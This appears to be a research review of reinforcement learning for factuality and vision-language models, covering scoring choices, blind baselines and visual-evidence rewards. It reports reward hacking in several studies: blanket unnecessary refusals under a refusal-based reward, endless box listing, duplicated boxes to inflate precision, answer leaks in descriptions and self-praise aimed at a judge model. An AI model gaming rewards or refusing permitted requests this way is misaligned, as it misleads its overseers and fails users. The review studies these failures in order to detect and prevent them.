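| Change in scoring | Effect |
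|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other instructions, for methods with long answers |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on other instructions rises from 0.101 to 0.781 |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | The untrained model's precision falls from 0.351 to 0.140 |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
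| Replace GPT-4o with an open judge model | The untrained model's accuracy on TruthfulQA rises from 41.6% to 46.6% |

FAITH's score jumps when answers without claims are left out, because only about one in eight of its answers contained a claim. VeriScore gives the rest a precision of zero, so excluding them makes a model that rarely makes claims appear highly precise. The values of K come from different pools of models, since researchers usually set K to the median number of claims across the models they compare. A model's score can therefore depend on how many claims the other models make.

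The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when the evidence came from web search, but significantly above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia. Even with the same procedure, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

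The measured error rate also depends on how the model generates its answers. Ren and colleagues tested one model on 300 SimpleQA questions before KnowRL training. It got 78.0% wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, and an average of 62.5% wrong when they sampled five answers per question with some randomness. KnowRL training reduced wrong answers by 20.3 points in the first setting and 14.2 in the second, so changing the setting had about as large an effect as the training.

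Two of the researchers behind the reproduction checked VeriScore by independently labelling 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The other 35% of rejected claims had support that VeriScore missed.

If those rates applied to all claims, a measured precision m would correspond to a supported share of

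0.97m + 0.35(1 − m) = 0.35 + 0.62m

A measured precision of 0.35 would then mean that the evidence supported about 57% of the claims, and a measured gain of 10 points would be a real gain of about 6. These estimates are rough because the sample contained fixed numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. They also assume that VeriScore makes the same errors on every model. If one method leads a model to make claims that are harder to find online, VeriScore could rank that method too low.

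The relevance filter makes a similar mistake. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the losses of 4 to 15 points are an upper bound. The annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items were not claims.

### What the reproduction does not rule out

The conditions on the common benchmark were less favourable than in some of the original papers. Amatya and colleagues trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model. They trained a model with each method once, so chance could have hidden a gain or produced one. They tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may respond differently.

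FactGRPO had the weakest test, with 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original amount. Its average reward barely changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Because the model hardly learned to earn the reward, the run cannot show how the reward would affect factuality.

Amatya and colleagues left out FAITH's last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved documents and accounts for most of the published gain of about 10 points. They had asked all five research teams about differences between their papers and released code. When the study appeared, only the FAITH team had replied. It supplied the missing training data and confirmed that it had lost the configuration for the last stage.

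At least one difference on the study's list is not a real discrepancy. The study notes that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' released code gives no weight to the reward for detail, but their main published model didn't use that reward either.

The study is therefore stronger evidence about the scores than about the methods. It shows that these gains are hard to reproduce from the published materials, and that scoring choices can change the scores by more than the gains themselves. It does not show that full training with these rewards would fail.

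### Reporting a gain

For short answers, a credible report gives the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and did not attempt. KnowRL's drop from 9 correct answers before training to 2 after it is more informative than the rise in accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71%.

Reports of precision on long answers should also give the number of supported claims, the share of those claims that are relevant, and the number of answers that make no claims. A measure of coverage would help too. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and scores how many of them an answer includes, so irrelevant facts earn no credit.

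Researchers have to rescore the starting model in the same way as the trained one, because published baselines do not transfer between evaluations. The starting Llama model's precision on biographies was 25.9% in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' paper and 35.8% in the reproduction, which covered different people. A report should also name the evidence source, the judge, the value of K and the sampling settings.

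To attribute a gain to a reward, researchers need to score the model just before reinforcement learning and repeat the training several times to see how much results vary by chance. They should do the final scoring with a different checker from the one that supplied the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this in part, by training with their own fast version of VeriScore and testing with the original. Both versions can still miss the same errors, so people should also review a sample of the claims the checker accepted and rejected, taken from the model's output before and after training.

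## Training on image questions without the images

A vision-language model converts a picture into tokens and processes them together with the question. It can often answer correctly without using the picture. Some geometry problems give every length and angle in the text, and some multiple-choice questions have only one plausible option. When the text gives too little information, the model can still guess, because certain values, such as 30, 45 and 60 degrees, are common in textbook answers.

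A reward based on the final answer reinforces correct guesses made without using the image, along with any description of the image that the model made up before answering. Wang and colleagues call this kind of shortcut "perception bypass" in their survey.

To find out how much a model learns from its training images, researchers can train it without them and then test it with images. Any improvement must have come from something other than the training images.

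### Blank images, wrong images and missing text

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran this experiment on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams. They used GRPO to train two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 of the problems. One copy of each model trained on the normal problems, and three others trained on altered versions:

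- Every diagram was a blank image.
- Every diagram came from a randomly chosen problem.
- The diagrams were intact, but a program had deleted the conditions and the question from the text.

The researchers then tested all the models on intact questions from four benchmarks of visual mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
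|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| True images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training the smaller model with blank images produced half the gain of training with the correct images. For the larger model, blank images produced 86% of the gain, and random images did slightly better than the correct ones. This small lead does not show that random images are better, because the study reports only one result for each setting, and a score of 70% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

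Zhang, Peng and colleagues expected more from the version without text, because many of the diagrams include the lengths and mark the unknown with an arrow or a question mark. It did no better than the versions without usable images. Part of the gain may therefore depend on neither the text nor the image. For example, the models may have learned to finish with an answer in the required format.

The images' contribution also varied with the training questions. When the smaller model was trained on MMR1-V0, a mixed set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, blank images produced 83% of the normal gain. When it was trained on CLEVR, which asks about rendered scenes of simple shapes, they produced 72%. The larger model achieved 88% of its normal gain with blank images when trained on MMR1-V0, and when trained on CLEVR it did slightly better with blank images than with real ones.

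Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that some lucky answers contain sound reasoning about the text, which the reward then reinforces. Lucky answers are common enough for this to work. Before training, the larger model solved 9.7% of Geometry3K problems with blank images. GRPO can learn about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the chance of a right answer were 9.7% on every problem, about 40% of the groups of five answers used in training would contain both. The true share is lower because some problems are easier to guess than others.

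### The trained models still use images

Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models rely more heavily on text. Their own test with blank images at evaluation gives little support for that. These are the averages for the larger model:

| Training | True test images | Blank test images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 29.2% | 21.7 points |
| True images | 53.5% | 30.7% | 22.8 points |
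| Blank images | 53.2% | 31.5% | 21.6 points |

The normally trained model loses slightly more accuracy than the untrained one when the images are removed, so it still uses them. But training raised its accuracy by 2.6 points with images and 1.5 points without them, so more than half of the improvement did not require images.

One of the benchmarks, MathVerse, sorts its questions by how much of the problem the text contains. Normal training raised accuracy by 5.0 points on the questions with the most text and by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the others.

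These results support the narrower claim that much of the gain comes from better reasoning with text. True images added about half of the smaller model's gain and almost none of the larger one's. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for sound and video, where training on text alone beat training on audio-visual data. However, Zhang, Peng and colleagues studied only one family of models, and nearly all their questions were mathematical.

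### Reading a value and finding a point

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues confirmed the main result with three repeated runs of the smaller model. Before training, the model scored 17.5% on Geometry3K's own test questions. Training with true images raised this by 23.8 points, compared with 12.5 for plain grey images and 13.7 for no images. Learning the answer format cannot explain all of these gains, because grey images still produced 51% of the gain from true images on the 497 of 601 questions for which the starting model already gave a readable answer.

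For the larger model, grey images produced 78% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%. This suggests that true images helped it on problems like those in its training data, although they added almost nothing on the four broader benchmarks.

When Ye and colleagues removed the images at test time, no version of the smaller model improved by more than 5 points. The models trained without images had therefore become better at answering questions with images. A plausible explanation is that they had learned to reason better with values they still had to read from the diagram.

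To see which visual skills improved, the researchers tested models on pairs of plots that differed in one fact. A model had to answer correctly for both plots, so one that gave the same answer regardless of the image scored zero. The smaller model's score for reading the value of a marked point rose 14.3 points after training with true images and 13.8 points after training with grey ones. Training with true images barely improved its ability to find a named point and read its coordinate. That score rose 1.8 points with true images and fell 2.8 points with grey ones.

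In two longer runs that used true images throughout, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. A rising benchmark score with declining grounding resembles reward hacking, but the cause of the decline is unclear because these runs also differed from the shorter ones in several settings, including whether training could change the part of the model that encodes images.

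### Questions that a guess cannot answer

Ye and colleagues then wrote questions that a model would almost never get right by guessing. Each plot contained several labelled points, and a typical question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. A second version of the plot moved that point, which changed the answer (from −1 to 6, for example) but not the question. Without images, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 133 of 46,080 sampled answers right.

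The researchers trained this model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. With true training images, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and reached 87.5% after 100. With grey training images, accuracy was 38.5% after 30 steps. Across four repetitions, accuracy was an average of 35 percentage points higher with true images than with grey ones.

The grey-image runs received some training signal. In the first step, rewards differed within more than 60% of the groups for these coordinate questions, mostly because some answers followed the required format and others did not. Learning the format did not improve the model's ability to find points.

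In another version, the training prompts included both the true image and a caption that often contained the answer. The model earned almost the same reward during training as it did without captions, but its accuracy on new plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions. Both versions used the same scoring rule, so the difference came from whether the model needed the image to earn the reward. A final-answer reward can therefore teach a model to use the image, as long as the model can't get the answer by guessing or reading the text.

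Training only on the new questions lowered accuracy on a varied set of ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the new questions made up a third of the training data, accuracy on the ordinary ones was 51.9%, and the model still gained 27.5 points on the 20-point plots, compared with 33.0 for the new questions alone. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on photographs. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can improve perception when the training questions target it. This training raised one model's average perception score to 77.2%, compared with 75.7% for training on captions.

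### Blind baselines for image benchmarks

The same shortcuts can raise scores on benchmarks of visual ability. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos, and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

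The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading image models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows how much a model can learn from patterns in a benchmark's questions and answer options.

When asked 200 questions about nonexistent images, models described the images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, made up a licence plate number and diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most of them.

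The wording of the prompt also affects the blind baseline. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried. A baseline measured this way may therefore underestimate how well the model can do without the image.

The 70–80% figure needs a correction for chance. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images could keep 71% of that score by flipping a coin. Ye and colleagues correct for this with

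share kept = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

They applied it to the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions:

| Benchmark | With images | Blind | Chance | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |

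BLINK and MathVerse look equally easy to answer without images until the scores are corrected for guessing. Among the leading models, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy without images on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47%. If every question has five options, the correction lowers these shares to 57% and 25%. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but by their own counts Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

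Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. Three models choosing independently at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions, including ones that cannot be answered without the image. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong without the image, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

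Answering without the image is less troubling if the question does not require it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) used a judge model to assess whether questions needed their images. Of three benchmarks, only the radiology set VQA-RAD had questions that consistently needed the image and still led models to describe one they had not been given. *ASTERISM* (2026) draws 18,696 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks and, during selection, checks whether a model can answer each one from the text alone or from a single image.

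A real image can also contain too little evidence to answer a question. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded medical images that the model MedGemma had interpreted correctly. At the level of visual noise where its performance broke down, MedGemma still answered every question about skin lesions, and 63.6% of those answers were wrong. On eye scans, it answered 64.8% of questions at the corresponding noise level, but only 16.0% when the images were blurred instead. The training data for *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) include a small number of unanswerable questions and mismatched images to teach the model when to abstain.

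### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes models write more reasoning before they answer, which could make them pay less attention to the image. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from. All eight did worse on five perception tests. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone did better than those first trained to imitate written examples, so reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the decline.

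The researchers also varied how much individual models reasoned. In one method, they computed the difference between a model's average internal states during long and short reasoning, then added or subtracted part of that difference as the model wrote. As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. It peaked at a shorter length on perception questions than on mathematics, but leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both.

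This is stronger evidence about length than the comparison between models. Among the six 7-billion-parameter models on the study's own benchmark, the two that wrote the longest answers to perception questions had the lowest accuracy, but both had also been trained to imitate examples first. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not retrain any models to separate the effect of length from that of imitation, and all their models came from the same family.

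They attribute the errors to weaker attention to the image. *Attention* is a set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. In the reasoning models, image tokens received less weight and instruction words received more, especially when the reasoning was long. Later, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reported that attention to the image peaks early in the reasoning and then falls. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (November 2026) found the same pattern on four benchmarks, with the peak in the first few tens of tokens.

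The model may still have the visual information despite the decline. Attention weights add up to 1, so the image's share can shrink simply because the growing text adds more tokens to attend to. The model may also have stored what it needs from the image in its internal states for the early words. Still, *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that models tended to reason worse if they attended to the image mainly while giving the final answer.

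*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) argues that weak attention alone does not explain invented objects. It found that a model can attend strongly to a region of the image and still name an object that does not match what is there. In some cases, hiding the region that received the most attention removed the invented object from the answer, the opposite of what one would expect if too little attention had caused the error.

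Reinforcement learning can also increase attention to images. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents in four multi-turn environments. Attention to image tokens rose during training, and the agents became better at answering questions about their surroundings. The image encoder changed little, so the improvement came mainly from better use of the information it already supplied.

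## Rewards that check whether the model used what it saw

When training questions are easy to guess without the image, some developers change the reward instead of the questions. They award points for mentioning visual evidence in the answer, for drawing boxes around the right objects, or for writing a description detailed enough to answer the question without the image. Others subtract points when the answer stays the same after the video changes. Each of these changes adds another proxy that a policy can exploit.

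### Scoring refusals, answers and evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on requests that come with an image. The model should help with harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers used four sizes of the model Qwen3-VL, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate example responses, then applied GRPO with one of three rewards:

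- The *outcome-only* reward checks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Refusing earns 3 points on a risky request and −1.5 on a harmless one, while answering earns −3 and +1.5. "Outcome" here means the decision to refuse or answer, not whether the answer is correct.
- The *answer-aware* reward gives less weight to that decision and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer.
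- The *evidence-aware* reward also adds points for naming things on a list of what the image shows. It subtracts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward has two flaws that are visible before any training. If p is the probability that a request is risky, refusing earns more on average when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p), that is, when p > 1/3

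About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that ignored both the image and the text would do best to refuse everything. The reward also doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers to a harmless request. Any answer without a refusal phrase earns 1.5, minus 0.01 per word, plus 0.1 if it has more than five words. A six-word sentence about anything therefore scores 1.54, while a helpful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

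To measure the results, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. It received the image, the request, its risk label, a reference answer and the trained model's response. It then decided whether the response was hacking, for example by refusing unnecessarily or giving a generic answer that ignored the image. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of responses that the judge labelled this way:

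| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but the outcome-only reward was not safe even for them. The judge also rated each response from 0 to 10 alongside the response the same model gave before reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses scored lower than before, and the average rating fell by 0.64 points. The length penalty may explain why so many responses got worse when only 18.3% counted as hacking, since a short, bland answer can be less useful without being a hack.

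With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of that model's responses got worse, but the average rating rose by 0.22 points. Some responses will score lower after almost any training, so the share that got worse is most informative alongside the average.

Hacking also increased when the researchers added requests whose risk was unclear. For the smallest model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward. The outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an unclear request than for answering it, but the answer-aware reward gives more for answering, so a bonus for refusing cannot explain the whole increase. The test also included unclear requests, which may have made it harder.

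### Telling new failures from old ones

Because some of these failures may predate reinforcement learning, Yao and colleagues also look only at requests where the trained model's response earns more reward than its earlier response did:

newly rewarded failure rate = hacking responses whose reward rose / all responses whose reward rose

Suppose 40 of 100 responses hack the reward, and training raised the reward for 50 of the 100, including 30 of the hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, compared with an overall hacking rate of 40%, so the gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses. Failures left over from the starting model would have no particular reason to be more common among the responses whose reward rose.

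The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate for both the smallest and the largest models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware rewards, though the difference was smaller with the answer-aware reward. This is good evidence that training reinforced hacking, but the measure can include cases where the earlier response was also a hack. For example, if a long, unnecessary refusal became a short one, its reward would rise and it would count as newly rewarded, even though the model had already been refusing. A stricter version would count only cases where the judge had accepted the earlier response.

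All these rates also depend on a model's judgement. The evaluator belongs to the same family as the models it graded, and another Qwen model labelled the requests and wrote the reference answers. An error these models share could affect the labels, references and grades. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that they did not use large-scale human annotation.

### Keywords and a judge that sees the image

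The evidence-aware reward led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every model size. Its lists contain an average of 19 phrases per image, and a response can earn points by naming a knife or a table without saying anything true about it. Naming a quarter of the listed items adds about 0.38 points. If a third of a response's content words are in neither the list nor the reference answer, the response loses 0.53 points, even if those words are accurate. The reward therefore encourages a particular vocabulary, which is easier to learn than describing the image correctly.

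The four increases were small, between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points, and the test had only 320 requests. Chance could explain any one of them, but it is less likely to explain all four.

On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model that received the image. The judge added 1 point if the response's main claims matched the image, added 0.25 if some did, and subtracted 1 if the response showed no visual understanding. They instructed it to reject stock refusals that merely list objects. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5% with the judge.

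A judge that sees the image can check what a response says about a knife, while the keyword program checks only whether the word appears. This is a plausible reason for the opposite results, but the researchers tested the two checks on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate it. The same model also supplied the chart reward and measured hacking, so training may have taught the policy to score well with that model. A fairer test would use both checks on the same task and a different model to measure hacking.

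### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues also tested whether some training algorithms resist a bad reward better than others. They gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. The reward did not depend on the image or the request, so any policy that maximised it would be useless.

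They compared GRPO with RLOO and DAPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes the training update.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward, as it does with the rewards for abstaining. This probably explains part of GRPO's greater resistance here. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 5 and the rest get −1, that answer's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO.

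Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement to separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a probability, but the settings they report include only one such limit, so the cause is uncertain. RLOO's nearly constant rate may also be close to a ceiling, because the judge does not count justified refusals as hacking. A model that refused everything would still get credit on the risky requests.

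The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so the test partly measures how quickly each algorithm learns. Slow learning helps when the reward is wrong, but otherwise it lengthens training.

### Penalising answers that survive shuffled frames

A reward can also test whether the answer depends on the evidence by changing the input and asking again. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to answer questions about videos. During training, the model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames in random order. The reward was

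r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Xu tested the models on 640 new multiple-choice questions about the order of events and recorded the share of answers that shuffling the frames did not change. Without the penalty, this share stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16 of training, then rose abruptly to 0.91 by about step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

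In longer runs, the share levelled off at 0.91 with no penalty, 0.67 with λ = 1 and 0.48 with λ = 2. Accuracy fell too, from 0.82 to 0.61 and 0.55. Xu interprets this as the loss of accuracy that the shortcut had inflated, leaving answers that depend more on the video. The published figures allow one to work out what happened to each kind of answer:

| λ | Right, unchanged by shuffling | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
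|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

The strongest penalty increased right answers that depended on frame order by 13 percentage points and wrong answers that changed with frame order by 30 points. The model's answers became more sensitive to the video, but mostly in ways that did not help.

The reward encourages this. With λ = 1, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1. With λ = 2, the correct answer earns −1. A model that recognises an action from a single frame therefore earns more by giving a wrong answer than by giving the right one consistently.

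Random answers can do better still. Suppose the model cannot tell whether the frames are in order and picks the right option with probability c each time. Its average reward, with the correct format, is

0.1 + 0.9c − λc²

For λ = 1, the reward is highest at c = 0.45, where it is about 0.30, while answering correctly every time earns 0. Answering correctly every time is the best choice for such a model only if λ is at most 0.45, and Xu did not test any positive value below 1.

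The test is also an imperfect measure of whether a model uses the video. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can examine all of them and still give the same answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, note that a single well-chosen frame is often enough to answer questions from NExT-QA, the source of Xu's test. Xu chose questions about the order of events, but one frame may still be enough for some of them. The paired plots that Ye and colleagues used avoid this problem because moving a point changes the correct answer.

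Xu also added the penalty, with λ = 1, at different times to runs that had started without it. After 50 more steps, the share of unchanged answers was 0.60 when the penalty began before the abrupt rise. The share stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty began after the rise, and was in between when it began during the rise.

Xu concludes that intervention has a critical window, but the late run started from a higher share and had only 50 steps to bring it down. With λ = 1 from the beginning, the share still climbed to 0.89 before falling to 0.67, so an early penalty did not prevent the rise, and the share could still fall afterwards. A longer late run would show whether the delay does lasting harm.

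### Rewarding the right boxes

Developers can ask a model to show its evidence by drawing boxes around the objects it uses. The usual score for a box is *intersection over union*, the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, added such a score to rewards for a correct answer and a valid format. It is the average of two parts:

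recall = average, over correct boxes, of the best overlap with any predicted box

precision = average, over predicted boxes, of the best overlap with any correct box

They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with boxes, then ran GRPO with different parts of the reward. The test consisted of 405 difficult questions about small objects in crowded scenes:

| Reward | Correct answers | Average box overlap |
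|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and format | 38.0% | 27.2% |
| Answer, format and recall | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Answer, format and precision | 45.4% | 20.6% |
| All four | 50.4% | 44.0% |

Recall alone doesn't penalize extra boxes, and each one might cover a correct box, so the model learned to list boxes endlessly and never reached an answer. Precision removed the benefit of bad boxes, but when it was used alone, the model left out many objects. Combining the two raised accuracy by 12.4 points over the reward for answer and format, and by about three points on two other benchmarks.

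A model can also exploit the precision formula by repeating a good box. If it predicts one box with an overlap of 0.9 and two with no overlap, its average precision is 0.3. With five copies of the good box, the average rises to 0.64. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) prevents this by matching each correct box to only one predicted box, so the extra copies lower the score.

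The benefit is often smaller than in Wang, Li and colleagues' test. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, adding a box reward raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but only by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. When the model marked objects with points instead of boxes, the reward changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The researchers suggest that a point reward gives less guidance because moving a point within an object does not change the score. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) found that a box reward improved localisation but shifted some of the training away from choosing the right answer.

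Overlap works especially poorly for video, where the same object appears in many frames and several regions may support one answer. *SER* (2026) therefore has a judge model check whether each region the policy cites shows the named object and helps answer the question. The judge can accept good evidence that the annotators left out, but it also has access to the correct answer, so it may too readily accept a region as support for that answer.

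### Boxes that the answer does not need

A model may put a correct box around an object but reach its answer without using what is inside the box. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested for this with models that cite a box and a time span for each step of their reasoning. They blacked out the cited regions, ran the model again, and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong. They then repeated the test with boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames. The *cite gap* is the difference between the two shares.

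They ran the test on artificial videos of colliding objects and on real videos from NExT-QA. For one model trained on both, the cite gap was 0.089 on the artificial videos and 0.003 on the real ones. Averaged over five models in each case, the results were:

| Videos | Cited boxes hidden | Random boxes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 9.7% of correct answers became wrong | 4.5% |
| Real | 2.3% | 2.1% |

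Poorly placed boxes do not explain the small gap on real videos. About 60% of the boxes in those videos matched an object detector's result, compared with fewer than 20% of random boxes. Even when all of a response's boxes matched, the gap stayed near zero. Rewarding overlap would therefore have given credit for many boxes that the answers did not need.

Part of the reason is that the models cited objects in two of the 16 frames they received, but the same objects were visible in an average of 14. The answers depended on the objects, but not on the particular views the models cited. When the researchers hid the named objects in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they covered areas of the same size elsewhere.

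The training examples had also done little to train the models to rely on the cited boxes. Of 100 sampled examples from real videos, 92 only located and described objects, without explaining the events. Adding rewards for accurate boxes and necessary reasoning steps produced no measurable improvement. However, the researchers studied only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained only small adapters.

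A system can make its answers depend more on the boxes by passing them to the component that answers. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) separates finding the relevant region from reasoning about it. Random boxes lowered its accuracy, while its own boxes gave 93.2%, close to the 93.7% it reached with correct ones. These results are better evidence that the answers depend on the boxes than overlap alone, although a random box may also mislead a model that could have answered without any box.

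### Descriptions that replace the image

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for describing an image well enough that the question can be answered from the description alone. The model first describes the image, reasons and answers. It then answers again with only the question and its own description. The description earns 1 point if this second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training update calculates separate advantages for the two attempts.

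Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 52.2%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on the same data without the description reward. Two other models gained 1.7 and 3.5 points. The description reward seems to improve accuracy modestly, but the evidence that it reduces shortcuts is weaker.

Li and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it was correct but a separate judge model could not reach it from the model's description. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report that the average shortcut rate fell from 10.1% to 9.8% of all questions. However, the rate rose on three of the seven benchmarks, and a plain average of the seven published rates is 8.7% in both cases. The reward may have improved the answers without making the model rely much more on its descriptions.

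A description can also pass the test by stating the answer. For a multiple-choice question, "the correct option is B" is sufficient without any visual detail. *Seeing with You* (2026) uses a language model to detect such leaks and gives those descriptions no reward. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, use a separate, frozen language model as the reader. Their reward is

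(reader answers correctly) × (no leaked answer) × (penalty for repetition)

The first two terms are 1 or 0, and the third lies between 0 and 1, so a description with a detected leak gets no reward. A separate reader also makes it harder for the policy to use wording that only the policy would interpret correctly.

Neither safeguard checks whether the description is true. A model that invents a sighting of the mug can still earn full reward if the mug happens to be in the place described. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by favouring training questions that are hard to answer without the image.

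Scoring descriptions with a judge model leads to a different hack. In *Vero* (2026), some descriptions began to include self-praise, such as the claim that one "exhaustively documents every distinguishable visual element". Stricter grading instructions that penalised such remarks solved the problem in that experiment.

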